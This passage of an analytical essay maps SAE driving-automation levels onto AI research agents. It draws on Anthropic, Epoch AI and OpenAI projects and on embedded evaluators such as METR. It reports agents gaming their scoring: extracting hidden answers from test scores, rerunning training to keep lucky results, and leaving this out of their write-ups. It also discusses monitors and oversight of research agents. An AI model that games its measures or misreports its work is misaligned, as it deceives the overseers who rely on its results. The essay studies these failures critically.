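
Here *W* is the accuracy of the weak model and *S* is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct answers. *M* is the strong model's accuracy after training with the new method, which may use the weak model's answers but not the correct ones. If *W* were 60% and *S* were 80%, the two researchers' result of 23% would mean that *M* was 64.6%, and the agents' 97% would mean that it was 79.4%.

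Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days. They proposed ideas, designed and ran experiments, analysed the results, and shared findings and code with one another. The project took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison with the two researchers somewhat favors the agents. If the researchers worked eight hours a day for seven days, they spent 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. They tuned four existing methods, and the agents then received the code for those methods as a starting point. The team also gave each agent a different broad direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents converged on a few ideas, such as training a model on its own answers, and made slower progress. People had therefore done some of the tactical work as well as choosing the question. Still, most of the existing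 methods recovered only about 20% of the gap, so the agents found something that the researchers had not found by tuning those methods.

### The supervision project as a research domain

The table sets out the project's research domain using the six variables. The limits come from the team's description of the set-up, except for the $18,000, which is the amount the project spent rather than a cap.

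| Variable | Domain of the main experiment | Where the project left it |
|---|---|---|
| Subfield | Training a strong model under a weak one's supervision to judge which of two chat replies is better | Two methods also worked in mathematics, but only one worked in coding |
| Model scale | A teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion | On Claude Sonnet 4, one method gained half a point, within the range of chance |
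| Computing budget | Training runs of under two hours, about $18,000 in all | Stayed inside |
| Trust in the success measure | The gap recovered on hidden answers, with unlimited submissions | Agents used the scores to work out some hidden answers and to select lucky runs |
| Permitted data and tools | Chat datasets without correct labels, training code, a shared forum and code storage | On coding problems, agents obtained labels by running the code |
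| Length of project | Five days, with nine agents | Stayed inside |

Wen and colleagues tried the methods on new subjects and a larger model to find out how far they would work. The best method succeeded in both mathematics and coding. The other failed in coding because it relied heavily on the strong model's first guesses, which were much worse there than in mathematics. Limiting the methods to subjects in which the strong model already guesses well would therefore have been more useful than listing subjects, but the team could not have written that limit without running the tests.

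The transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret. The method estimates where the weak model is likely to be wrong, corrects its labels using the strong model's own leanings, and trains on the corrected labels. It had recovered 78% of the gap on small models. On Sonnet 4, the strong model's leanings were too weak to correct much. The team suspects that it extracted them badly by asking only for an immediate choice between two letters. It had also changed the model, dataset and training systems together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of scale. In ISO's terms, Anthropic's production models are part of the target operational domain, and the project had not shown that its design domain included them.

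The agents left the domain when they exploited the scoring system. An agent could find the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether its score rose. Agents also trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting values and kept the result that happened to score best. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block the old ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours.

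Cheating probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a method that relied only on leaked answers would have been unlikely to work on new datasets. But people had to discover the cheating, because the agents did not report it as a failure. These agents would be at Level 2 on a scale like SAE's, even though they worked for days without instructions. A higher level would require a reliable way to detect when the score no longer measured what it was supposed to.

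### How the boundary can move

A later project shows that an AI company can widen a research domain quite quickly. Anthropic had Claude look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Anthropic measured how much of the gap between a model's original scores and perfect scores each method closed. The results ranged from 26% to 96% across the ten behaviours. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen during its research, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones it had worked with.

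Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 a production-scale model to work on, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of its usual safety training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Claude could therefore do useful research on a large commercial model, as long as the problem came with scores it could improve.

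Anthropic also compared Claude's methods with proposals from 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Claude's methods did better, but the researchers could not test and revise their proposals as Claude could. Anthropic therefore treats the result as evidence for having people refine Claude's ideas, rather than as a direct comparison between Claude and the researchers.

In this project, a second AI agent read each method before it ran and enforced two limits. Claude could not simply copy its own behaviour into the other model, and Anthropic rejected methods that harmed the model's general abilities. This is a practical way to monitor a research domain, since the agent doing the research does not have to recognise every violation. A separate check of about 1,600 transcripts found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the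 cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but it warns that future models might not.

The scores improved, but their meaning remained uncertain. Anthropic's tests did not cover political bias, for example, and could miss rare failures or abilities that the training had damaged. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A research domain based on this project would have to name the behaviours and tests it covered, because "making AI models safe" covers far more than Anthropic measured.

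Any research domain should also include a date and the name of the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A domain based on one model's tests could be too narrow for its successor within months, but assuming that every limit had expanded would be as careless as reusing the old domain.

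### When the agent has to find a new method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time, blocked their internet access, and asked for a new method that would beat a strong existing one. Neither model had seen the paper describing the human method.

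By a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it slowed training considerably. After Epoch AI adjusted for the slowdown and counted only improvements within the task, Sol's share fell to 15%, and that gain apparently came from copying techniques it already had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their reasoning shows that they recognised it would have this effect. Fable 5 described its repetitions as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone who relied on the write-ups would have thought that both agents had stayed inside the domain and succeeded.

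Epoch AI's test looks much like the supervision project on the six variables. In both, agents worked on training methods with fixed resources and a numerical score. Yet they recovered 97% of the gap in the supervision project and at most 15% of the human gain in Epoch AI's test. The difference is partly due to the standard of comparison. Anthropic's two researchers spent a week tuning known methods, whereas Epoch AI's agents had to match a new method that was already good enough to publish. The definition of a research domain should therefore include the expected result alongside the six variables, because otherwise improving on a week of tuning and matching a published invention could have almost the same description.

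Coming up with the idea was only part of the difficulty. Epoch AI also tested newer models that showed signs of having memorised the paper, and they still did not fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several disappointing experiments. The test covers only one invention, so it is weak evidence of a general limit on what agents can invent. Fable 5's result may understate what Anthropic's models can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues note.

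### When nobody can score the answer in advance

Kirgis and colleagues also removed the numerical score. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting unfamiliar data. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with the goal of producing a paper worthy of a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two original papers were asked to grade the results as conference submissions.

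The researchers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on unfamiliar data 1 out of 6. The agents had searched the literature, fixed computing faults and run hundreds of experiments, and their initial ideas resembled the researchers' own early approaches. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other considered six approaches, dismissed them all within 14 hours, and never tried a different solution in the remaining 110.

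People had already chosen the questions, so these failures were in the part of the job that a research level would still include. That part is more than engineering, because an agent must still decide which evidence would answer the question and when to start again. Both agents did worst at these tactical decisions.

The agents also had plenty of warning, because an AI reviewer rejected every draft in 15 rounds of revision and identified many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Detecting the edge of a domain is useful only if it changes what the system does next, so this was a design flaw, just as it would be in a car that responded to disappearing lane markings only by describing them more carefully.

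The agents in the experiment could not stop until they had produced a paper, which may have encouraged the one working on unfamiliar data to argue that its task was impossible. A better design for a bounded research agent would let it report that it had found no answer and list what it had tried. Such a report would be the research equivalent of a vehicle pulling over, and would probably have been more useful to the authors than a weak paper.

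Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail at open-ended research. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. The core team also disclosed that some of its members already doubted that runaway self-improvement was imminent. These are good reasons to be cautious about the exact scores, but the papers' faults were serious enough that a little bias would hardly have changed the verdict. GPT-5.6 Sol's work in the repeat had many of the same problems, although it used a more realistic dataset.

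Experts were not much better at predicting the boundary. Before the experiments, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except one software bug. Wen and colleagues' agents also succeeded in several directions that the team had expected to fail. Companies should therefore base a research domain on tests of the agent and use experts' expectations mainly to decide what to test.

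A research problem can be clear even when the instructions are vague. GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller OpenAI model, Luna, from what The Decoder describes as a fairly underspecified prompt. Kirgis and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that this saved its researchers several weeks. But improving an existing model is familiar work, and researchers can test the model afterwards.

In a smaller example from Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude little more than some text and access to a group of computers where a software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that Anthropic says would normally have taken two to three days. The instructions were loose, but success was easy to judge because the jobs would either crash or keep running. At least for current agents, a precise measure of success seems to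 matter more than detailed instructions.

### Whether a domain leaves room for discovery

Engineers can survey existing roads and list the conditions a car will meet, but researchers cannot survey a result before it exists, and the most valuable results may change how they describe their subject. King counts this kind of change among the unsolved problems of automated science. Douglas Lenat's programs AM and EURISKO, built in the 1970s and 1980s, explored how a machine could generate its own concepts, but how it could invent concepts that its designers had not specified remains an open question.

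The objection is that genuinely new research will fall outside any domain that people specify in advance. Suppose that in 2016 a company had built an agent to improve recurrent networks, then a standard design for machine translation. The Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, appeared a year later and did not use recurrence. The agent could not have discovered it without leaving its domain.

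The best reply is that a domain should limit the conditions of the work and leave the method open. A driving domain specifies types of road and weather without listing every car the vehicle will meet. The company in the example mistakenly specified the kind of network. It could instead have specified translation models up to a certain size, a computing budget, permitted datasets, and a score on hidden sentences. An agent could have invented the Transformer within those limits.

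The supervision project offers some evidence for this reply. One of its agents developed a method called overlap density, which favours training examples whose weak labels fit the way the strong model groups similar text. The method recovered 75% of the gap, and Wen and colleagues cite it as an example of an idea so unfamiliar it seemed "alien". The agent found it without using larger models or changing the score, and the team could still understand how it worked.

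Leaving a domain does not have to end a project either. SAE's traffic jam feature hands control to the driver when the road clears, and the trip continues. A research agent that needed a larger model could likewise stop, explain why, and let a person decide whether to extend its domain. This would delay some discoveries, but for an agent with access to a company's most powerful models, the delay would often be worth it.

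The reply works less well when the agent needs to discover that the success measure itself is wrong. Suppose an agent has to make a model more truthful and is scored on how often people believe the model's answers. The agent could raise its score for months by making the model more persuasive. To discover the problem, it would have to question the score, which would not count as progress under any measure in its domain.

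Wen and colleagues argue that as agents take over proposing ideas and running experiments, the main bottleneck in AI safety research will be designing tests that agents can reliably improve on without exploiting the tests' flaws. Agents might help design those tests, but that work would need its own standard for a good test, which for now is largely expert judgement. A domain for designing tests would therefore have to include a person who checks whether each test measures the right thing, which would keep the agent at Level 2 or below.

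## Who assigns a level and how the claim could be checked

The company that builds a research agent will usually state the agent's level and domain, and it has a stake in what it claims. Carmakers are in the same position because they assign their own vehicles' levels, which SAE International describes as "assigned, rather than measured".

### A level as a statement of intent

A level describes how the maker designed a feature to share the driving with its user. The maker assigns the level based on what it learned while designing, developing and testing the feature. SAE leaves this decision to the maker because nobody can write a complete set of tests that would conclusively identify or verify a feature's level.

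Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves, but only where the road has a shoulder. A tester who never tried one on a bridge without a shoulder might well call it Level 4, though its engineers would know it was Level 3. The Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium of carmakers, met the same difficulty when it devised a method for sorting features into SAE's levels. Its *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety Final Report* notes that classifying a feature correctly would require the manufacturer's own description of how people should use it.

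Even a tester who knows what to look for needs many trials to show that a system rarely fails. If the system gets through *n* independent trials without failing, the tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. At that confidence, 300 trials without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1%, but ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million trials. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

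A failure alone doesn't change the level. Someone who falls asleep in the driver's seat at Level 3 is still the fallback-ready user in SAE's scheme, even though they can no longer do the job. This rule makes sense if the main purpose of a level is to let people know their duties. A driver has to know before setting off whether to watch the road, and a level that changed after each malfunction wouldn't help with that.

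Evidence can still count against a claimed level. SAE accepts that a feature is not Level 4 if it occasionally relies on a remote person for the fallback. A car that stalls at a junction has malfunctioned, which does not in itself change its level. But if its maker employs people to take over whenever it reaches that junction, the car relies on them and was at Level 3 all along. Staff rotas and user instructions may therefore be better evidence of a car's level than its crash record. SAE adds that reclassifying such a feature as Level 3 does not make it "unsafe" or "non-compliant", because J3016 imposes no requirements.

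### Test vehicles

Under SAE's rule, a prototype that its maker intends to be Level 4 is Level 4 during road tests, even if a test driver has to watch it constantly and often intervene. Koopman objects that J3016 classifies vehicles by intent rather than capability and has no category for road testing. He gives testing its own mode because the test driver is there to compensate for possible design defects, a job that takes special training. The label "Level 4" suggests that no driver is needed, but a pedestrian who steps out in front of the prototype depends on the test driver.

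A company can also understate the level, which Koopman sees as a loophole in California's testing rules. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* (2020) gives separate advice for test drivers, and Koopman recommends it as a model. But it does not cover tests of Level 1 and Level 2 features, on the grounds that a driver supervises those anyway. A prototype that a company called Level 2 would thus fall outside both the guidance and the state's rules, though the person in the seat would be doing the same work as if it were labeled a higher level.

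SAE's rule suits engineers, who would otherwise have to reclassify a design whenever a colleague sat behind the wheel. But Koopman is right that it gives other road users too little information. A company could meet both needs by stating the intended level and the current supervision together, for example "designed for Level 4, now in testing with a trained driver". AI companies need such statements even more than carmakers do, because their researchers often use an agent for real work while still testing it.

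### How regulators fill the gap

The 2016 US federal policy made manufacturers responsible for determining the automation level of test and production vehicles, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The road safety agency NHTSA would review each designation and advise the manufacturer if it disagreed.

California relies on permits instead. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering a service to the public, and it requires companies to report collisions during testing. When the department barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026, it based the decision on what the cars had done in construction zones. It did not have to determine what Waymo's engineers had intended or whether the cars were still at Level 4, and it left Waymo to produce evidence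 that the problem was fixed.

No company needs a permit of this kind to let an agent do research in its own data centres. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the safety frameworks that AI companies now follow voluntarily to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies. For now, outsiders depend mostly on what companies disclose.

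### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, "according to our measurements", it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined the intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, measured the result and graded itself. Carmakers also assign their own levels, but they use SAE's definitions, so outsiders can at least dispute whether a car meets them.

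OpenAI's definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that "can" carry out a task might succeed nine times in ten or one time in three. OpenAI also does not explain when a task is well defined, though many research tasks become well defined only after somebody has done the difficult part.

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain infrastructure. These sums are good evidence that staff find agents useful, but they don't show how independently the agents work, since a company could spend as much on agents that needed correcting every ten minutes.

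| Part of the claim | What OpenAI disclosed | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Research tasks | A breakdown of agents' output by kind of work | Whether public models can do similar tasks |
| Well defined | No criterion | Nothing, without seeing the instructions |
| Under human direction | That people set priorities and judge results, and how often they intervened | Nothing, without logs or interviews |
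| Up to a few days of human work | Rising success rates, with an intervention figure for tasks of four to eight hours | Public models' success on tasks that people have timed |

The third and fourth rows are the weakest. Tasks of four to eight hours are at most a day's work, and even on those, agents usually needed help or failed. Outside tests of public models are useful but would not settle the claim, since OpenAI's staff may have better models, tools and instructions than outsiders.

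OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI more modestly describes a researcher that "can work under human supervision". If the results depend on that supervision, the system would be at Level 2 on a scale like SAE's, even if its questions were original. If people supervise only as a precaution, it could be at a higher level. OpenAI should say which it means well before 2028, because if it waits, it can choose whichever meaning its system satisfies.

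### What the embedded evaluators can see and publish

An outsider with access to logs and staff could check much more. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. No template contract existed for this arrangement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

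Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов (2026) gives the terms for METR's six researchers in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in November (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two of the four have also published details, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

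| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk staff, who may talk to METR as to colleagues | Its own assessments, without a veto. Anthropic can require cuts in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say whether it finds them justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, evaluations and internal use of models, for six people over four months, within an agreed scope | Its findings, and the conditions and limits of its work |
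| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's tests of models' alignment after training, for six weeks on site | Its view of how good those tests are, and the conditions its staff worked under |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's pilot and its choice of evaluators but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. The published terms support this argument, since the evaluators' access ends after six weeks and an employee's usually does not. Apollo's team will look for models that try to subvert their own oversight, and Transluce's will examine tests for deception and similar behaviour. Neither assignment includes checking whether OpenAI has a research intern.

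METR has already shown how access can correct a public claim. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

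METR also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

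Readers cannot retrace most of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. Under the terms of that assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, a much broader right than the one in the October agreement. METR could at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

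Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its disagreement with Anthropic over the threshold, published two months later, is some evidence that these ties do not keep it from disagreeing publicly. The objection about authority is harder to answer. California could take Waymo off the freeways, whereas METR can only publish, and only for as long as Anthropic gives it access.

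If a company claimed a level, evaluators could check the claim quite well. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's stated safety claims. "Nobody needs to be on call for these training runs" would be a good claim to test. An evaluator could ask for the on-call schedule, find out who received alerts last month, and ask those people what would have happened if they had ignored the alerts.

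### Three agents and SAE's five questions

What follows is a trial classification. Neither SAE International nor any of the companies has assigned these levels. For research, SAE's questions might become:

1. Does the agent write code or run experiments on a sustained basis? If it does neither, Level 0.
2. Does it do both together? If not, Level 1.
3. Does it also notice whatever goes wrong, including a wrong result, and respond? If not, Level 2.
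4. Does it also bring the work to a safe state when it cannot go on? If not, Level 3.
5. Does it work only within a stated research domain? If so, Level 4. If not, Level 5.

A coding agent that changes code and runs experiments at a researcher's request is Level 2 if she is responsible for checking its work and correcting its mistakes. It remains Level 2 even if she gets tired and accepts every change unread, just as a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver.

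The research intern is harder to classify because of the phrase "under human direction". Direction might mean only choosing the task, which would be like giving a car its destination and would not lower the level. It might also mean following the work and correcting it. OpenAI's agents still need frequent steering on harder tasks, so Level 2 is the safer classification. To justify Level 3, OpenAI would have to show that people mostly intervene after a request from the agent or an obvious failure. An evaluator could then recheck a random sample of results that nobody had questioned. If 300 results contained no hidden errors, the rate of such errors would probably be below 1% for tasks of that kind.

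The agents in Anthropic's supervision project were at Level 2 because the project relied on people to notice wrong results. The team inspected the agents' work and tried to block each trick it found. The agents' cheating, which people had to discover, doesn't settle the level by itself. Under SAE's rule about failures, the same cheating would be a defect in a Level 3 or Level 4 system if Anthropic had designed the agents so that people could trust their work without checking it.

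| Agent | Provisional level and domain | What rests on evidence | What rests on declared intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered coding agent | Level 2, for code that the researcher can read and test | That it writes and runs code | That the researcher checks everything |
| Research intern | Level 2, for well-defined tasks of up to a few days | That people often intervene in tasks of up to a day | That it can do longer tasks, and what "direction" means |
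| Supervision project agents | Level 2, for training small chat models against a hidden score | That they did the work and people found the cheating | Whether people were supposed to look for cheating, since Anthropic stated no level |

The evidence is best for the supervision project, because the team published its failures along with its method. OpenAI's evidence for the intern is a set of summaries that only OpenAI can trace to individual tasks. The questions cover whether somebody has to check the work but not how often, so all three agents come out at Level 2, although the first may need attention every few minutes and the last ran for days.

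### What a Level 5 research claim would have to say

SAE defines Level 5 by comparison with a typically skilled driver, who can manage almost any public road. No researcher has a comparable range. For example, someone who studies what happens inside language models may be unable to write efficient code for AI chips. Level 5 research therefore has to be defined by comparison with a typical specialist in each subfield, which requires a broader range of skills than any one person has. But a system could meet this standard in every subfield without ever having an idea as important as the Transformer, because typical specialists don't have such ideas.

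Some limits should not count against the claim. By the reasoning behind SAE's exception for national borders, neither a law against using certain medical records nor a shortage of chips would disqualify a research system. The test is whether a typical specialist with the same computing power, budget, data and permissions could do the work. If the specialist could reach an answer in ten experiments but the system needs a thousand and lacks the chips to run them, the limit is the system's ability.

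It is less clear whether restrictions imposed for safety should count. A company might keep an agent away from its most powerful models under a general policy that also applies to most of its staff, which resembles a legal border. But if the company restricts the agent because it has broken out of its test environment before, the restriction reflects a fault in the agent and should count.

The claim must also specify who performs the fallback. At Level 5 the system performs it, and in research this includes withdrawing wrong results as well as stopping runs. The system cannot be responsible for stopping its own misconduct, so the company would need a separate automatic monitor. If safety depended on an engineer answering the monitor's alarm, the engineer would be a fallback-ready user and the system would be at Level 3. People could still keep the power to intervene. Under SAE's rules, a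 passenger in a car without controls can pull an emergency stop lever without lowering the car's level, because safety does not depend on anyone pulling it.

The claim must also cover the choice of research questions. A suitable wording might be:

> "The system chooses research questions, designs and runs experiments, and judges the results in every subfield of AI. In each, it can do whatever a specialist with five years' experience could reasonably do with the same computing power, budget, data and legal permissions. When it cannot continue, it stops safely. When it finds an error, it withdraws every result that relied on the error. A separate automatic monitor stops the system if it exceeds its permissions. People can also stop it at any time, but safety does not depend on them doing so."

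Five years is arbitrary, and a company could defend three or ten, as long as it chose before testing the system. Outsiders could refute this claim more easily than confirm it, because they would need to find only one kind of research that ordinary specialists can do and the system regularly cannot. The company would then have, at most, a Level 4 system, and would still have to state its domain.
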